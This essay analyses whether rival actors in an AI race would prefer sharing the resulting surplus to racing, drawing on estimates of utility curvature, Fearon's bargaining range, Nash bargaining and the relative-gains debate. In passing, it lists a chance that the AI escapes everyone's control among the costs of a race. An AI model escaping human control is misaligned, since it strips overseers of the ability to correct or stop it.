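An actor may want several things at once. A government could care mostly about its citizens' comfort and safety, which become harder to improve as resources grow, and slightly about something that never runs out, such as the number of happy lives it can create. One simple way to represent this is

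u(r) = log₁₀(r) + 0.0001r.

At the 10 units that each rival holds in Moorhouse's example, the logarithmic part is worth 1 and the linear part 0.001. The true value of γ there is 0.998, which no economist could distinguish from the 1 of a pure logarithm by observing the actor's behaviour around that point.

Here is p* for an even split with a floor of 1 unit, with and without the linear part.

| Prize | Logarithm only | Logarithm plus small linear part |
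|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 84.0% |
| 100,000 | 94.0% | 64.7% |
| 1 million | 95.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 million | 95.7% | 50.3% |

As the prize grows, this actor first becomes slightly more willing to share, then much less willing. By the time the prize reaches 10 million units, the actor behaves almost exactly like a linear one. If the linear part of its utility is a thousand times smaller, this shift still happens, but at prizes roughly a thousand times larger.

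The example suggests that even a very large surplus may not make sharing attractive. As the surplus grows, the decision depends increasingly on the actor's values whose returns diminish most slowly, and those values may not have visibly affected its behavior when it was poorer. An actor could therefore sincerely believe it had logarithmic utility and be wrong.

### Evidence from working hours

Measurements of γ for individuals cluster around 1. This is inconvenient because values slightly below 1 have very different implications for large prizes than values slightly above it.

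Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, uses people's responses to changes in pay to limit how high γ could be. If extra money quickly lost its value, people would respond to higher wages by working much less. Suppose someone who lives entirely on wages gets a 1 percent raise. An hour of work now buys 1 percent more, but because the worker is already consuming 1 percent more, each additional purchase is worth about γ percent less. The value of an hour's work therefore changes by about 1 − γ percent, so the worker should want to work more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Researchers have generally not found that higher wages cause sharp falls in working hours, so γ can't be very high.

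Chetty applies a more general version of this reasoning to 33 sets of published estimates for groups such as prime-age men, married women, retired people and low-income families. The average γ is 0.71, with individual values from 0.15 to 1.78. These figures assume that working doesn't affect how much people value consumption. If consumption makes work less painful, people might keep working after a raise even though extra money otherwise means little to them, and the true γ would be higher.

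Chetty limits this possibility by looking at how much people cut their consumption when they lose a job, become disabled or retire. The largest effect that seems compatible with these studies raises the average γ to 0.97. γ could exceed 2 only if wage increases reduced working hours more sharply than in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

For the 10,000-unit prize, the threshold p* for an even split is 80 percent if γ = 0.71 and 91 percent if γ = 0.97. At the extremes of Chetty's range, it is 55 percent and 99.9 percent. If γ were 0.71, no prize, however large, could raise the threshold above 82 percent.

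### Evidence from happiness

Layard and colleagues instead compare how happy or satisfied people say they are at different incomes. They use six surveys, which cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and include about 212,000 observations of people aged 30 to 55. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, control for factors such as age, education, marriage and employment, and then find the best-fitting γ. The six estimates range from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate is 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. Separate estimates by sex, age, education and marital status range from 1.13 to 1.44.

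The happiness scale stops at 10, so happy people might bunch near the top and make utility look more concave than it is. Layard and colleagues find some evidence of this, since their prediction errors are smaller for people predicted to be happy. Correcting for it lowers their estimate only slightly, to 1.24. The correction relies on the assumption that true happiness, after accounting for people's circumstances, varies equally at every level, which is difficult to check.

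Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo (2014), in *Risk Aversion at the Country Level*, adapted this approach to 40,655 people in 75 countries. Their data come from the 2006 Gallup World Poll, which asked people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They found a mean of 0.98 and a median of 0.94 across the country estimates, and they recommend logarithmic utility for economic simulations.

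The estimates for individual countries are much less certain. They range from 0 to 3 and are based on an average of only about 540 respondents per country. At the 10 percent significance level, the researchers could not reject γ = 1 in 63 countries, but they also could not reject linear utility in 28 or γ = 2 in 22. These estimates describe each country's residents, and its government's attitude could be quite different.

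Newer research mostly finds that happiness rises with the logarithm of income. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) used 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults about their feelings during daily life. Both these feelings and overall life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was the same for high and low earners, and there was no sign of the plateau at $75,000 a year that influential earlier research had found. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used two algorithms that were not given a formula for the relationship, and both closely followed the logarithmic curve.

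The average may hide differences between people. Killingsworth later worked with Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman, one of the researchers who had reported the plateau, to reconcile the two findings. They concluded that happiness follows the logarithm of income on average but flattens above $100,000 for the unhappiest 20 percent. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier research instead of estimating it, and that their method allows happiness to jump there.

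Very rich people seldom appear in these surveys, so Killingsworth compared American workers with a group of millionaires from around the world and another from the Forbes 400 list of the wealthiest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 in the wealthy groups. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes.

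This is evidence against a low ceiling, although a correlation can't show that the money caused the satisfaction. The wealthy are also hard to place on the income curve, because the study identifies them by their assets, not their annual income. CBS News puts those assets at $3 million to $7.9 million, but anyone on the Forbes list would have had far more. The scale also ends at 7, so people who average close to 6 can gain only about one more point, and this kind of survey could hardly register the effect of becoming a thousand times richer again.

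### Evidence from risky choices

Estimates of γ from people's gambles vary widely, which makes them hard to rely on, even though they might seem more relevant to a race for AI, itself a gamble, than estimates from working hours or moods. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows in which contestants were close to risk-neutral, a study of insurance purchases that implied a γ above 10, and research on stock market returns that would require a γ of around 30 or more.

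In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people spread their consumption over time, while separating it from their willingness to wait. They found that published estimates are too high on average because some results are more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this publication bias, they found an average γ of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

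If the high values described the curvature of utility, almost nobody would race. At γ = 10, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is worth only as much as a guaranteed 1.08 units, and it's hard to believe anyone is that cautious. Chetty concludes from the gap between the labour and financial estimates that something other than diminishing returns must make people so careful with investments and insurance. Chetty also cites Matthew Rabin, who showed that expected utility theory can't explain substantial caution about moderate stakes without predicting unreasonable caution about large ones.

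This other source of caution, whatever it is, could still discourage an actor from racing. But it may not grow with the stakes at the rate implied by a utility curve, so someone who overpays for car insurance would not necessarily accept a small share of an AI surplus.

### What governments assume

Governments need a value of γ to appraise public spending. If people in the future will be richer, an extra pound will be worth less to them, and the higher γ is, the less weight that pound should get today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* sets γ at 1 and assumes that consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. The product of the two adds 2 percentage points to the annual discount rate.

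In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) propose a higher value of 1.25 for the United Kingdom and consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible. They would also use 1.25 to compare people alive today, for which the current guidance uses 1.3. Under their proposal, a pound going to a group with half the median income would count about 2.4 times as much as a pound going to a group at the median.

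Freeman and Groom give most weight to choices about how to distribute resources across society, such as tax schedules. They also consider happiness surveys and expert opinion, and regard private saving, insurance and risk-taking as less direct evidence. They weigh the evidence this way because they take the number to represent how society should value consumption at different levels, not simply the preferences of a typical consumer.

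Such choices can also change with the government. US guidance from November 2023 allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, using the same kind of formula. The White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

Official values of γ are therefore weak evidence about how a state would behave in a race. Officials use them to weigh the consumption of some citizens against that of others, and they provide little information about how the state values territory, computing power or influence abroad. Freeman and Groom also advise against relying too heavily on a standard schedule of discount rates for very large or transformational projects, and want an explicit welfare analysis instead. A thousandfold increase in national resources would presumably count as such a project.

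### How far the AI case goes beyond the data

Killingsworth's 2021 data cover incomes from about $10,000 to over $500,000 a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*. That is roughly a 50-fold range. Layard and colleagues excluded about 5 percent of observations at each extreme, partly because incomes there were often mismeasured or temporary, and found no clear relationship between income and happiness among the excluded observations. Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo trimmed their data similarly.

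Moorhouse's example covers a 10,000-fold range, from the loser's 1 unit to the winner's 10,000. To compare this with the incomes in Killingsworth's data, suppose that the 10 units each country holds today correspond to an average income of $75,000 a year. The losing country's citizens would then average $7,500 a year and the winner's $75 million, while an even split would give people in both countries an average of $37.5 million. Killingsworth's data stop at about 67 units, or $500,000 a year. The choice between sharing and racing depends on comparing 5,000 units with 10,000, and both amounts are far above that limit. Even the 50-fold growth at the lower end of Bostrom and colleagues' calculation would raise the average income to $3.75 million, more than seven times the highest income in the data.

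Utility curves that are identical up to 67 units can differ widely beyond that point. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to 67 units. If it stays logarithmic, p* for an even split of 10,000 units is 92.5 percent, as before. If the curve goes flat at 67 units, half the prize is worth as much as all of it, so nobody has a reason to race unless they are certain to win. If each further unit adds as much utility as the 67th, p* falls to 51 percent. Killingsworth's income data stop at 67 units, so they fit all three curves equally well. The higher satisfaction of the wealthy groups is evidence against the flat curve, but it doesn't show which of the other two is closer to the truth.

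The curve might also change if advanced AI changes what money can buy, since every estimate of γ reflects what it could buy at the time. If AI let people pay for the extra subjective life that Bostrom describes, additional resources could be worth more than any extrapolation from present incomes suggests. If it instead made good health, housing and education very cheap, people would need fewer resources to reach a high standard of living, and the value of additional resources beyond that point might fall faster than under logarithmic utility.

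## What linear payoffs do and do not imply

Income data can't show whether an actor would value the last thousand units of an AI surplus as much as the first thousand. But people with certain moral, religious or selfish aims would, because those aims give them a use for more resources at any scale. Such people don't need insurance, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to race. If racing causes no losses and both sides agree on the odds, an actor with linear utility is indifferent between racing and accepting a share of the surplus equal to its chance of winning. Its choice therefore depends on other things, such as the losses a race would cause.

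### Reasons to want more at any scale

The most familiar reason comes from impartial ethics, and it explains Bostrom's example of someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible. If a happy life is good, it's hard to see why it should be less good because many other people are happy too. A moral view is additive if it treats the value of a world as the sum of separate contributions from everyone in it. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's welfare, is the simplest example. Critical-level utilitarianism is also additive, but counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that on any additive view the value of future people depends linearly on how many there are.

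Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, is not additive. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. An average utilitarian would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5, because the new people could never bring the average up to 2.

That ranking can change when the average includes everyone who exists. Suppose there is a background population of 1,000 trillion other people and animals whom the choice doesn't affect, with an average welfare of 0. Raising the 10 billion people to 2 brings the overall average to about 0.00002. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 instead brings it to about 0.0015, which is 75 times as high. With so many others, each new person changes the average by nearly the same amount, so value rises almost linearly with the number of new people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large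 enough background population, average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare. They prove the same for some views on which extra lives have diminishing value.

They also argue that the background population is very large, since it includes past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens. But how large it must be depends on how many lives are at stake. The winner of an AI race who settled many galaxies could create far more people than have ever lived on Earth, and the argument would then need a huge population elsewhere in the universe. More people also wouldn't necessarily be better, because each new person who was less happy than the background average would make the outcome worse.

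Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose value grows only with the logarithm of the number of happy lives, but our universe is a tiny part of a much larger multiverse. Our actions could then change the total number of lives by only a minute fraction, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range. Hubinger thinks the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics already establishes that we live in such a multiverse, though many physicists reject that interpretation.

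The running example shows how strong this effect can be. A logarithmic actor that counts only its own resources will accept half of 10,000 units unless its chance of winning is above 92.5 percent. If it also counts 1,000 units that exist elsewhere regardless of the outcome, the threshold falls to 75 percent. If it counts a million such units, the threshold is 50.1 percent, and the actor behaves almost like one with linear utility.

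Hubinger's argument is about happy lives, not money, so it doesn't apply to someone who would run out of good ways to turn resources into happy lives. A person could also care specifically about what happens in this universe, though Hubinger considers that as odd as caring about the number of happy people per acre. More seriously, the argument works only for gambles whose outcomes vary across the multiverse. If the race depends on a fact that is the same everywhere, such as whether a certain technical approach can work, similar actors win or lose together and the stakes are no longer a tiny part of the whole.

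Linear aims need not be altruistic. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies, and someone who wants more and more shrines to their own image. Ideological and religious missions can also be linear if their followers measure success by the number of converts or settled worlds. So the aim that comes to dominate as an actor grows richer may not be generous. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what they would earn from a 5 percent return.

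Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that trade might also leave people with linear preferences holding most resources. Cautious owners would give them risky claims on distant parts of space in exchange for safe resources near Earth.

The philosopher William MacAskill finds the consequences of linear value hard to accept. He imagines a future in which a very large population lives extremely well, war is over and nature has recovered, but nobody ever settles beyond the solar system. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so civilisation could have been more than 10^22 times as big. On a linear view, a 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around all of those stars, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the smaller good future. MacAskill is also uncomfortable with gambles that don't involve tiny probabilities, such as a 90 percent chance of extinction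 and a 10 percent chance of a society 20 times as large, which a linear view values at twice the certain outcome. He doesn't claim to have a better theory, since views on which value diminishes have serious problems of their own.

Someone who shares MacAskill's reaction has at least partly concave values. Someone who doesn't may still have no reason to race.

### A tie that any cost will break

Linear utility removes the insurance motive for a deal, but it doesn't give actors a reason to race. Suppose two linear actors compete for 10,000 units, and one has a 60 percent chance of winning. Ignoring the single unit that the loser keeps, the race is worth 6,000 units to the favourite and 4,000 to its rival. These add up to the size of the prize, so a 60–40 split is as good as the race for both. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik gives the example of a faction that wants only paperclips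 and is twice as powerful as one that wants only staples. Both are indifferent between dividing the universe two to one and fighting for all of it at those odds.

Any cost of racing breaks the tie in favour of a deal. In Fearon's model of war, state A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two states c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. If both states have linear utility, they both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

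p − c_A and p + c_B.

If an AI race would destroy a tenth of a 10,000-unit prize, a favourite with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect 5,400 units from racing, and its rival 3,600. Any deal that gives the favourite between 5,400 and 6,400 units is better for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It also exists if the states are risk-averse, and is usually wider.

Costs in this formula are measured relative to the stakes, so a fixed cost matters little when the prize is enormous. If each side would instead spend 5 of the 10 units it has today on the race, the bargaining range would run only from 5,995 to 6,005 units, a width of 0.1 percent of the prize. Ordinary spending on chips and researchers therefore gives linear actors little reason to settle. Costs that grow with the prize, such as wartime destruction or a chance that the AI escapes everyone's control, give them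 much more reason. By comparison, two logarithmic actors at even odds have a range 9,800 units wide even if racing is free.

A linear actor should still race if the share it is offered is too far below its chance of winning. For example, an actor with a 60 percent chance of winning should refuse an equal split, even though it may look fair, unless the race would destroy at least a sixth of the prize.

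Optimism can also eliminate the range. In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each player $20, two players who are both certain of victory each value war at $80, so no division can satisfy both. The range shrinks when the two estimates of winning add up to more than one, and it disappears when the excess is greater than the combined costs as a share of the prize. With $20 costs, two players who each put their chances at 65 percent could still agree. If an AI race would destroy a tenth of the prize, two equally confident sides could agree only if neither put its chances above about 56 percent.

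Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could share this information, but each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Similarly, an AI developer's rivals can't tell how good its unreleased model is, and they have reason to doubt what the developer says about it.

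Racing can be better than sharing if the other side might not keep the bargain, whatever the shape of an actor's utility.

The model also assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are competing for. Fearon is sceptical that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, link several issues together or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts without a war. Lotteries suit linear actors particularly well, because they value a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize exactly as much as 60 percent of it, and a lottery avoids the losses from racing.

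In practice, people may refuse such compromises. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that it occurred to anyone to have the two candidates alternate. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for something else they hold sacred. A rival with a religious or ideological mission might therefore reject a share even when its odds of winning would justify accepting it.

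### When only one side is linear

A deal is much easier to reach if even one side has concave utility. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where the company is roughly neutral about risks of a few million dollars and the customer is risk-averse, so both gain from the contract.

Suppose a linear actor and a logarithmic actor have even odds of winning a race for 10,000 units. The linear actor will accept no less than about 5,000 units in a deal, while the logarithmic actor will accept anything above 100. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives the logarithmic actor between 100 and 5,000 units than race.

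These limits don't determine which deal they will make. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured in that side's own utility from the point where negotiations fail. Here, if the logarithmic side receives x units, the product is

(5,000 − x) × (log₁₀ x − 2).

The product is largest when x is about 1,380.

| Logarithmic side receives | Linear side receives | Logarithmic side's gain in utility | Linear side's gain in units | Product |
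|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.70 | 4,500 | 3,145 |
| 1,380 | 8,620 | 1.14 | 3,620 | 4,126 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 1.40 | 2,500 | 3,495 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

The linear side gets 86 percent of the prize despite having only an even chance of winning it. The logarithmic side is still much better off than in the race, since it gets nearly 14 times the smallest sure amount it would have accepted instead of racing. But it would have received 5,000 units if its rival had been logarithmic too. Its caution greatly reduces its share, because the deal protects it from an outcome that the linear side barely minds.

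Nash's solution assumes that both sides know each other's utility and that nothing else, such as a norm of equal division, affects the result, so it isn't a prediction of what real governments would do. But it shows that a deal can be good for both sides and still be very unequal.

### The advantage of seeming linear

If the logarithmic side could hide its caution, it could ask for more. Suppose it persuades the linear side that its utility is the square root of its resources. The linear side would then believe that the logarithmic side needs at least 2,550 units to accept a deal, and Nash's solution would give the logarithmic side 3,720 units instead of 1,380. The linear side would still gain 1,280 units compared with the race. If the logarithmic side persuaded the linear side that it was also linear, the only possible deal would give it 5,000 units, and the linear side would gain nothing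 by agreeing instead of racing.

Two rivals with logarithmic utility who both pretend to have linear utility take a similar risk. Each would accept about 158 units if it had a 55 percent chance of winning. If both claim to have linear utility and a 55 percent chance, each demands 5,500 units, for a total of 11,000 out of 10,000. They would then have to race or admit that they were bluffing. An actor's declared indifference to risk is therefore poor evidence of its actual utility.

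These figures reflect a general theorem that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. As *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it, a bargainer who is more averse to every risk gets a worse deal under Nash's solution, whoever the opponent is. The theorem covers bargaining in which the outcomes are certain and the result of failing to agree is fixed. In an AI race, failing to agree leads to a gamble, which looks worse to a more cautious side and so weakens that side further.

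Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is fragile, because weakness in bargaining comes from fear of a breakdown, or of an outcome about as bad, rather than from caution in general. They prove that for any bargainer there could be another who is more cautious about all other risks yet gets a better deal from every opponent. A government that is careful with public money could therefore still be a tough negotiator over AI, if it isn't very afraid of a race.

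Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, identify an exception. If the agreement might leave a player worse off than no agreement would, a more risk-averse player must receive better terms. An AI deal can easily carry this risk, because a side that holds back may never receive its share. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends up with only 1 unit. The linear side's minimum acceptable share then rises by 11 percent, from 5,000 units to about 5,560, while the logarithmic side's rises by 67 percent, from 100 to 167. The logarithmic side still has the lower minimum, but its caution gives it a stronger claim to compensation when the deal is unreliable.

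Other models of bargaining also weaken the case for pretending to have linear utility. In a model by the economist Osborne, a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. Volij and Winter (2000), in *On Risk Aversion And Bargaining Outcomes*, replace expected utility with a theory by Menahem Yaari. They find that under this theory risk aversion affects the result only when the players are risk-seeking and the bargain is random, and that in those cases greater risk aversion increases a player's share.

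### What linear actors can gain together

Two linear actors can gain from a deal even when the race itself wastes nothing, as long as they want somewhat different things. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs stars for energy and another that needs planets for their iron and carbon. Suppose there are 5,000 units of each, and each faction values its preferred kind at 1 per unit and the other kind at 0.5. Winning everything is worth 7,500, so a race at even odds has an expected value of 3,750 for each faction. If one takes the stars and the other takes the planets, each gets a value of 5,000, a third more than it expects from racing.

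Trade between two linear actors can at most double the value each gets. Forethought considers two people who each control a galaxy, one of whom cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. If they could design a society that was almost perfect by both standards, each would get nearly two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Forethought also points out that people with similar values may have the least to offer each other. Two groups that worship different gods can't easily use the same resources to serve both gods, but either group might find a good compromise with an environmentalist.

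Much larger gains are possible if many people place a little value on the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values, but only a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, everyone chooses the simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousandfold gain.

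The essay calls the civilisations a "moral public good", something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The gain doesn't depend on diminishing returns, since everyone in the example has linear utility. The agreement is also far better than a race, because if the million people competed at equal odds for all the galaxies, each would win one galaxy on average, which is what they started with.

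In this kind of example, joint funding is better than separate spending when the number of participants, multiplied by the value each places on the shared good relative to their own project, is greater than one. A million people who each value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects easily meet this condition, but two rival states would each have to value it more than half as much. If they valued it at 80 percent, spending all 10,000 units on it would be worth 8,000 to each, compared with 5,000 from a race at even odds. If they valued it at 40 percent, they would do better to divide the prize and spend their shares separately.

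Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely. In a larger example, a society of 10 billion people has $100 trillion. Each person wants basic goods, which have diminishing returns, and private and shared goods, which have linear returns. A single person who controlled all the money would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private goods. If everyone had an equal amount but couldn't coordinate, they would spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private goods. If they could coordinate, they would spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on shared goods.

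Coordination is difficult because everyone would prefer to let others pay. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if 90 percent of them join, but each person would still hope that enough others sign. A Forethought essay models this for 100 million people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.001 percent of a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract took effect, it would cost each signatory $1 and bring each a benefit worth $900, but the chance of that happening would be only 0.001 percent. The essay concludes that government taxation is more reliable. Two rival states have no government above them, so they would have to find some other way to hold each other to a joint project.

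The argument also depends on people having some values in common and spending more on shared goods when those goods become cheaper. Forethought acknowledges that people today often behave as if they spend a fixed fraction of their money on altruism, however much good each dollar would do. If they kept doing this, coordination wouldn't increase their spending on shared goods.

### Convex actors and lotteries

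Tomasik's example of convex utility is someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If utility is r², where r is the amount of resources, an even chance of 10,000 units is worth as much as a guaranteed 7,071. Two such actors could not agree on a split, because each would demand more than half. Even if the race would destroy a tenth of the prize, each would demand about 6,360 units.

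Tomasik thinks that such agents are rare. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, because such a leader would accept a series of bets likely to destroy the state. He doubts that many leaders have had such preferences.

A convex actor and a concave one can both gain from a deal in which the convex actor takes on some of the other's risk. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes two friends who will either both end up with 10 gold pieces or both end up with 40, with equal probability. The convex friend agrees to give the concave one some gold if they end up with 10 each, and the concave friend agrees to give the convex one the same amount if they end up with 40 each. Suppose the amount is 10 pieces, and the utility of r pieces is r² for the convex friend and √r for the concave one. The deal then raises the convex friend's expected utility from 850 to 1,250 and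 the concave friend's from 4.74 to 4.97.

In a contest over 10,000 units, the actor with utility r² could likewise agree with a logarithmic rival on any split that left the rival between 100 and 2,929 units. Steep enough convexity rules out any agreement. An actor whose utility doubles with each additional unit would need at least 9,999 units to give up an even chance of 10,000, which leaves the rival at most 1 unit when it would accept no less than 100.

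Two convex actors can do better with an agreed lottery than with a race. If a race would destroy a tenth of the prize, both would prefer to toss a coin for all 10,000 units, because the winner would get more and the loser would be no worse off. One commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposes such a lottery, with the odds weighted by each side's power. Another points out that after the toss, the loser has little reason to hand anything over. A lottery therefore needs enforcement as much as a division does. The loser also has more to gain by breaking the agreement than it would under a division, because it would otherwise get nothing.

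## When rank matters more than wealth

The linear, concave and convex actors considered so far all care about how many resources they have. An actor might instead care about how much it has compared with its rival. The shape of its utility would still matter, but so would whether it values absolute or relative resources, and a larger surplus might no longer make sharing more attractive.

If an actor values only its fraction of the total, half of 10,000 units is worth as much to it as half of 10 million, so the size of the surplus does not affect its choice. The table gives p* for an even split in three such cases, assuming the loser of a race keeps nothing.

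| What the actor values | Utility of losing, half and winning | p* | When both rivals prefer an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fraction of the total | 0, 0.5, 1 | 50% | Never (at even odds both are indifferent) |
| The square root of its fraction | 0, 0.71, 1 | 71% | When neither has more than a 71% chance of winning |
| Dominance | 0, 0.3, 1 | 30% | Never |

The actor in the last row cares only about whether it dominates its rival, equals it or obeys it. Equality is worth 0.3 to this actor and a race at even odds is worth 0.5, so two of them would race. If one side's chance of winning fell below 30 percent, it would prefer equality, but its rival, with a chance above 70 percent, would refuse. Two actors who care only about rank can agree on equality only if they value it more than half as much as dominance.

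An actor that values its fraction of the total can still be very cautious. With a prize of 100 units, the bounded curve r / (r + 10) gave a threshold of 92 percent for an even split. With a prize of 10,000 units, the threshold rises to 99.9 percent. But if r is the actor's percentage of the total instead of its units, the threshold is 92 percent whatever the size of the prize.

Actors that value only their fraction of the total also have no reason to make a deal to avoid waste. If a race would destroy a tenth of the prize, two actors with linear utility over resources would have a good reason to settle, but these actors would not, because the winner would still hold 100 percent of whatever survived. They also gain nothing from growth. If two rivals hold 10 units each today, each already has half of the total, so neither would consider an even division of 10,000 units an improvement.

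### Relative gains between states

Political scientists argued through much of the late 1980s and early 1990s about whether states think this way. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states cooperate even without a world government. Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that they had misunderstood why the lack of a world government makes states reluctant to cooperate. In his view, states worry about being cheated, but they also worry that a partner will gain more than they do, even if it keeps its promises.

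Grieco expressed this with the formula

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose two states with 10 units each could make a deal that gives one of them 4,000 units and the other 6,000. A state with k = 2 would refuse the 4,000 units, because the gap of 2,000 counts against the deal twice over and cancels the whole gain. It would rather stay at 10 units than become 400 times richer and fall behind.

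However, a higher k doesn't make a state more eager to race for a fixed prize when the alternative is an even split. If the loser keeps nothing, p* is 50 percent for every value of k, because the formula assumes that a state enjoys being ahead as much as it dislikes being behind. A state that disliked being behind but took no pleasure in being ahead would be more cautious, with a p* of 75 percent at k = 1. Concern about relative gains can therefore favour an equal division over a race, but it makes unequal divisions much harder to accept.

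Duncan Snidal found that this concern prevents cooperation mainly when there are only two states. Suppose each state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. With two states, a deal that gives one 80 units and the other 120 is worth −40 to the first, so it refuses. Even a deal that gives each of them 100 is worth nothing to either. Now suppose there are ten states, and two of them make the first deal while the remaining eight get nothing. The state that gets 80 falls behind its partner but gains on the remaining eight. The average gain of the nine states other than itself is about 13 units, so the deal is worth about 67 to it.

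Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Suppose an AI deal gives each side 5,000 units. If a side could get 8,000 by breaking the deal while its rival kept it, it would be tempted even if it didn't care about the gap between them. If the conflict would leave it with only 4,000 units and its rival with none, it would keep the deal unless its k in Grieco's formula was above 0.25.

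An AI race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, where Snidal's analysis offers the least hope for cooperation. It offers more hope if other countries or companies could catch up, because two leaders that exhaust themselves in a race would both lose ground to everyone else. This gives the leaders a reason to share with each other, though not necessarily with anyone else.

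Robert Powell rejected the assumption that states must want either absolute or relative gains. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but a state that gains more today may be able to use its advantage to attack the other tomorrow, so a relative loss now can become an absolute loss later. If using force would leave the attacker worse off, the same relative loss does little harm and states can cooperate. The states have the same preferences in both situations but face different levels of danger.

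For an AI surplus, it would then matter most whether the richer side could turn its extra resources into force. Suppose a state with logarithmic utility can either accept 4,000 of 10,000 units or race at even odds, with the loser keeping 1 unit. The share has a utility of 3.60, and the race has an expected utility of 2. The state should accept unless it thinks there is more than a 44 percent chance that its richer rival will later reduce it to 1 unit anyway. Better defences or limits on weapons could remove this objection to an unequal deal, but a state that simply hated being second would still object.

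In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler suggests that technology could make defence stable even between actors with very unequal resources, so that one side's wealth need not threaten the other's security. He doesn't defend the claim there and says it needs further investigation. The claim matters a great deal because without secure defences, even states that care nothing for rank have to pay attention to their rivals' shares.

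The political scientist Steven Miller thinks the original choice between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals". In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), he discusses a case in which India accepted the status quo with China. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, so India lost in relative terms, whatever goodwill followed. One side's share of a fixed good always comes at the other's expense, so unequal terms alone can't show that either side cares about rank.

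### Power over others

Power might seem a more natural goal of an AI race than wealth. Bostrom and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that power has diminishing marginal utility. Someone can either have power over one life, their own, for certain, or take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of no power. Both options give power over one life on average, but they think most people would much prefer the certain one. They conclude that it would be desirable to keep power widely distributed, at least enough for people to control their own lives.

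This is good evidence that people value control over their own lives, but weaker evidence about how they value power over others. The gamble puts the person's own freedom at stake, which is probably worth far more to them than control over a stranger. A better test of how quickly the value of power over others diminishes would leave the person's freedom alone and offer a choice between power over ten other people for certain and a 10 percent chance of power over a hundred. Someone could refuse the original gamble and still choose the 10 percent chance here.

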